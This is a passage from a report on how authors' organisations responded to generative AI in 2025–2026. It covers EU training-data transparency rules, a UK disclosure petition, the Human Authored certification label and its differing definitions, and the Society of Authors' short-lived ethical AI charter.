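The duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Large companies made use of the delay. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rules took effect and Google released Gemini 3 in November, both with only brief descriptions of the training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found just five summaries, none from a major provider, after an exhaustive search that ended on 12 January 2026.

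More companies complied as enforcement approached. In *EU AI Act training transparency*, Maynard counted summaries for eleven models in July 2026, including ones from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By early August Blankvoort's research group in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, had assessed 39 summaries and considered 20 others missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* mentions summaries from Anthropic and Mistral. Either those two had published in the meantime, or Maynard had overlooked them, which would be easy to do, since the researchers found some summaries only by accident, on pages that simple searches missed.

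On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand corrections and to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, an amendment passed that July, left both duties in place. Its long delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains.

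A company that releases a new general-purpose model in December 2026 must have a copyright policy and publish a summary at once. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to do the same for models released before 2 August 2025, which include many of those in the American lawsuits. They may leave gaps in the summaries for these older models if they explain why they cannot reasonably recover the information.

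The labelling rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. That grace period has just ended. Companies do not have to mark output from before August, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen confirmed the Commission had asked leading developers about copyright compliance as well as safety, but would not name them. The replies go to the AI Office rather than to authors, but the summaries are public, so British writers can read them as easily as writers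 in the EU.

### The International Authors Forum and the 2024 statement

The IAF cannot rely on any single legislature, so it has published principles for governments everywhere. They go further than the AI Act in several respects. Barone sets out demands for outside audits of AI systems, and for ombudsmen or similar bodies that would let authors complain without the cost of a lawsuit. The demands also include a right for authors to end a licence and have the company make its model "unlearn" their work. Unlearning would be difficult because training combines the influence of every work in the same parameters. The surest method is to retrain the model without the book, which is very expensive.

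The International Authors Forum (2025) later asked for a regulated system that identifies the specific works in training data, which the EU's template does not do. It also warned publishers and others not to assume that old contracts included AI rights, since nobody had thought of such uses when authors signed them. The Society and the Guild have seats on the Forum's steering committee and may have helped shape these positions.

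In October 2024 the IAF also backed a much shorter statement organised by Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive. It described the unlicensed use of creative works for AI training as a major and unjust threat to the people who made them, and said that such use must not be permitted. More than 10,000 people and organisations had signed by the time Barone called for more signatures in *IAF call for support to sign a Statement on fair AI training*. Barone considered the statement especially timely because the British government was considering an opt-out. The Guild promoted the statement too, but it is unclear whether the Society signed it.

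### The British petition

On 29 April 2026, a petition opened on the UK Parliament's website as part of a campaign by the Creators' Rights Alliance. It called for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. According to downthetubes' *New UK petition calls for greater transparency on AI "training data"*, the Society joined the call and asked people to sign, but insisted that it was not taking a stance of "humans against the machine".

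Such a law would give the novelist the answer that is usually missing from the EU's summary. It could also provide the evidence that Getty lacked in London about where training took place. PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* reports that witnesses to a House of Lords committee had asked for companies to disclose the region, along with the source and legal basis of their data. Technology companies resisted these demands.

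The petition closed on 29 October with 14,048 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *Protect creators' rights*. That was enough to require a government response but far below the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate, and a modest result for an alliance that represents more than 500,000 creators. The government replied that greater transparency can help rightsholders, but that people disagree about what companies should disclose and how. It promised to examine best practice as part of a wider review of creators' control over their work online, and to consider the proposed duty, but did not commit to legislation.

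## The shared Human Authored label, 2025 to 2026

No law in the UK, the EU or the United States requires a publisher to tell readers that AI wrote a novel. Since January 2025 the Authors Guild has offered authors a logo to show that a person wrote their book. Mary Rasenberger said at the time that the initiative "isn't about rejecting technology", and that authors could still use AI for spell-checking or research, according to The Bookseller's *US Authors Guild launches Human Authored certification*. The Guild first limited the label to its members and later opened it to all authors of books published in the United States, according to its annual report (Authors Guild, 2026).

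The Society launched a British version at the London Book Fair in March 2026, and the Writers' Union of Canada followed in November. The Australian Society of Authors has discussed the label with the Guild and the Society.

The Authors Guild thinks it makes more sense to label books written by AI, and has campaigned since 2023 for laws and retailers' rules that would require this. In the meantime, its members wanted a way to distinguish their own work, according to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. The Society of Authors called its own scheme "an important sticking plaster" in the absence of AI labelling, according to a Guardian editorial that Currier (2026) reposted.

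### Who owns the mark

The Guild owns Human Authored as a registered certification mark, a kind of trademark that the owner licenses to others whose goods meet a set standard. Authors sign a licence with the Guild to use the logo, and anyone who prints it without one infringes the trademark.

Under American law, the Guild can lose the registration if it fails to control how people use the mark or unfairly refuses to certify goods that meet the standard. The duty to control use obliges the Guild to spend money on enforcement. The rule against unfair refusal may be one reason it opened the scheme to non-members.

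Trademark rights are national, so the American registration does not apply in the UK. To act against a fake logo there, the Society would need its own British registration or a licence from whoever holds one. The three organisations describe their arrangement only in general terms. The Guild says it offers the mark in the UK through its "sister organization", the Society. The Writers' Union of Canada says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it launched its programme "in partnership" with the other two. The contracts do not appear to be public, so it is unclear who owns the mark in the UK and Canada, whether the Guild receives any fees, and whether it could stop the other two from using the name.

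### Registering a book

In the United States, an author first creates an account. The Guild has already verified its members' identities, but non-members must show identification to Veriff, an outside company, and pay $10 per title. The author then enters the book's details, including an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and signs an agreement promising that the text is human-authored. If a book has several authors, each must sign before any can download the logo.

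The Guild gives every title its own registration number and lists it in a public database, where readers can check a book and report misuse. The logo can go on the front or back cover, on the book's page at an online shop, or in publicity for that title. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* require the logo to be between a quarter of an inch and an inch across on a cover. Authors who don't follow these guidelines are in breach of the licence.

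An author who makes a false declaration breaches the licence and infringes the trademark, and may also be committing consumer fraud. The Guild says it will send legal warnings, ask retailers to remove the books and sue if necessary. It is less clear what the Society or the Canadian union would do. In the UK, anyone selling a book with a false label could also be breaking consumer law, which prohibits misleading claims about products.

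The British and Canadian schemes are open only to members and cover only books published since 2020. The Canadian union says it chose that date because machine-written books were extremely rare before then. The Guild has no cut-off date and accepts unpublished manuscripts. The Canadian union does not accept co-authored books for now. It accepts picture books, but the declaration covers only their text. It also lets translators register a translation separately from the original. The Society has not yet extended its scheme to illustrated works, which leaves out many of the illustrators it represents.

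These rules can produce odd results for books published in several countries. The Guild determines eligibility by where a book is published, so a novelist in Leeds with an American edition can register it for $10 without joining either organisation. To use the label on the British edition, the same novelist would have to join the Society.

### Three definitions and three books

The Guild requires that people wrote the whole text, except for a *de minimis* (trifling) amount. It took this test from the US Copyright Office, which requires applicants to exclude any larger amount of AI-generated text from a copyright claim.

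According to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, authors using the Society's scheme declare that they did not use a generative AI model to produce the work. They may use one for "assistive purposes", such as spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming and research.

The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* makes a similar distinction, but first requires the text to be the author's "own intellectual creation", made through "skill, labour, and judgment". British and European courts have used these phrases to decide whether a work is original enough for copyright, so the union may have borrowed them from the Society.

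The table applies the three definitions to three imaginary novels.

| How the author used AI | The Guild | The Society | The Canadian union |
|---|---|---|---|
| To check the spelling | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| To outline the plot with a chatbot | Qualifies if the outline is very general; otherwise against the "spirit" of the scheme | Probably qualifies, since brainstorming is allowed | Qualifies |
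| To generate one chapter from a prompt | Does not qualify | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |

In the United States, the Authors Guild allows software to correct individual words in labelled books, but not to rewrite full sentences. Many grammar checkers now offer to do both, so an author could break this rule by accepting too many suggestions.

The Canadian union and the Guild differ most over a novel outlined with AI. The union lists outlining as an acceptable use. The Guild objects when AI develops the characters and plot, even if none of its text appears in the book, because it considers these part of the author's creative expression. But the Guild's formal definition covers only the text, so it would have a weak case against an author who took a detailed plot from a chatbot and wrote every sentence unaided.

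A generated chapter disqualifies a book everywhere, but a smaller amount of generated text might not. Two or three generated sentences in a long novel could count as trifling in the United States, but the Canadian definition has no such allowance. It is also unclear whether a book qualifies if the author generates a chapter and then rewrites most of it. The Canadian union will not advise on individual books, so authors have to decide for themselves before they sign a legal declaration.

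### Uptake and the Brussels session

Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that over 1,400 authors had joined the British scheme by September 2026 and registered more than 2,000 books. Those who joined make up about 11 per cent of the Society's members, a respectable share after six months, especially as some members are illustrators. But they registered only about one and a half books each on average, and the total is a tiny fraction of the books published in Britain since 2020, so for now a reader cannot infer anything from the absence of a label.

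The Society has been promoting the label to writers' organisations elsewhere. In June 2026 more than 80 delegates from 27 countries met in Brussels for the EWC's annual assembly. The EWC invited the Society to present Human Authored at its Burning Issues Forum, which also covered library lending payments, audio streaming and book bans. The Society hoped that other EWC members would start national schemes.

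Dillon says the session was popular, and that delegates commended the scheme and shared the Society's frustration that governments had not made AI developers label their output. They also raised concerns, which Dillon does not specify. The EU's labelling duty was about to take effect, but it leaves room for a voluntary label on novels. When the Canadian union launched its programme in November, it listed only Canada, the UK and the United States as taking part. None of the EWC's other members seems to have started a scheme by then.

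### Does a signature prove anything?

The most common criticism is that nobody checks what authors declare. The Blog Herald's *The Society of Authors just launched a label* (2026) criticised the British scheme for running "entirely on an honour code".

The Guild replies that it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated text. It also points out that the book trade already depends on unverified promises. Authors guarantee in their publishing contracts that their work is original, and publishers rely on authors being legally liable if it isn't.

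This comparison is only partly convincing. Plagiarism often comes to light because another writer recognises the stolen passages and has good reason to complain. A generated chapter seldom has an obvious victim, so the deception may never be discovered. A publisher can also recover money from an author who breaks a contract, but a reader who spent £10 on a novel is unlikely to sue.

The Guild's precautions should work better against people who mass-produce books under invented names. They would have to verify their identity, pay for each title and stay within an annual limit on new registrations. None of this would stop an established novelist who generated a chapter to meet a deadline. Enforcement is also expensive. The Guild expects to need at least one employee to look for misuse, and says total costs could easily reach six figures.

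John Degen of the Canadian union has answered the criticism by calling the label a promise, not proof. That description is fair, and more modest than the union's claim in its publicity that the logo gives readers "confidence that a work is genuinely crafted by human creativity". The promise still has some value, because authors who sign it risk their reputations and, in the United States, a lawsuit.

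The label is also difficult to use because publishers usually control a book's design and production. The Guild offers a small, text-sized logo for authors whose publishers refuse to print the full version on the copyright page. It does not allow the mark on AI-generated cover art, although many authors have little say over their covers. An editor might also run the manuscript through an AI tool after the author has signed the declaration. A publisher with thousands of titles would have to track all this and might reasonably conclude that the label was unworkable.

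### The Charter of Ethical AI Use

In October 2026 the Society tried to get publishers to make promises of their own. Davis (2026), in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*, lists the Society's partners as the Creators' Rights Alliance, the Guild, and the writers' organisations of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The novelists Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier backed the charter. Albanese (2026), in *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*, reported that Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin, who chairs the Society's board, urged the whole industry to sign.

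The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) is a voluntary code for publishers, agents, prize bodies and other organisations. Signatories pledge to assess the risks before using generative AI and to publish a policy on it. They also promise to ask creators before using their work to train a model, to prefer AI services with licensed training data where they can, and to disclose when AI content makes up a material part of a published work. The seven signatories at launch included the Society, the other three national writers' organisations and one book publisher, Alma Books. The Guild helped create the Charter but was not among the seven.

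Many of the Society's members were furious. The day after the launch, Ganley (2026) apologised in *CEO Blog* for failing to explain the Charter's purpose. Ganley wrote that the Society still opposed generative AI and that there could "never be any truly ethical use" of it, because of how companies had trained the models and the harm to the environment and disempowered communities. But publishers were already using AI "in the shadows", and the Society wanted them to commit publicly to saying where and how.

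In *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, the novelist KJ Charles objected that the writers' organisations had apparently signed in their members' names without consulting them. Charles also thought the Charter would let publishers advertise themselves as ethical without any checks or consequences, and called it naive to expect a pledge to restrain companies that use AI to cut staff.

Charles was right that the Society had contradicted itself. Ganley ruled out ethical use, yet the Charter's first commitment is to "promote responsible and ethical use" of generative AI. Charles went too far in saying that the Charter required no action, since publishing a policy and obtaining consent are specific duties, but nobody was responsible for enforcing them. In the United States, by contrast, an author who misuses the Human Authored logo may face legal action from the Guild.

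By 19 October the Society had put a survey online, the *AI Charter feedback form* (2026), which asks whether such a charter has any value in principle and suggests changes such as removing "ethical" from the title. On 21 October, a week after the launch, the Society announced that it would withdraw from the Charter to give itself time to listen, according to Davis's *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026). Entangled Text's *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026) reports that Ganley also promised to take members' views back to the Charter's partners.

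The Society's leaders probably had the legal power to sign, because its articles of association (2022) provide for decisions by a management committee. Their political mandate was narrower. At the general meeting in May 2024, 97 per cent of votes supported the resolution refusing consent to AI developers, and 1,929 members voted in the meeting's ballots, according to The Indiependent's *SOA Takes Stand*. The resolution gave the Society good grounds for writing to technology companies and supporting American authors in court, because both pursued what members had voted for.

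The Charter was a compromise over how publishers might use a technology that many of the Society's members reject altogether, and they had not voted to authorise it. A union that wants to make such a compromise with foreign partners needs to consult its members while the text can still change. The Society set up a survey within days of the launch, so it could presumably have set one up beforehand.

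The Society kept working with the same partners after its withdrawal, and the Canadian label followed in November. The Society had scheduled a discussion of the Charter for its annual general meeting on 19 November, but does not appear to have published the outcome.
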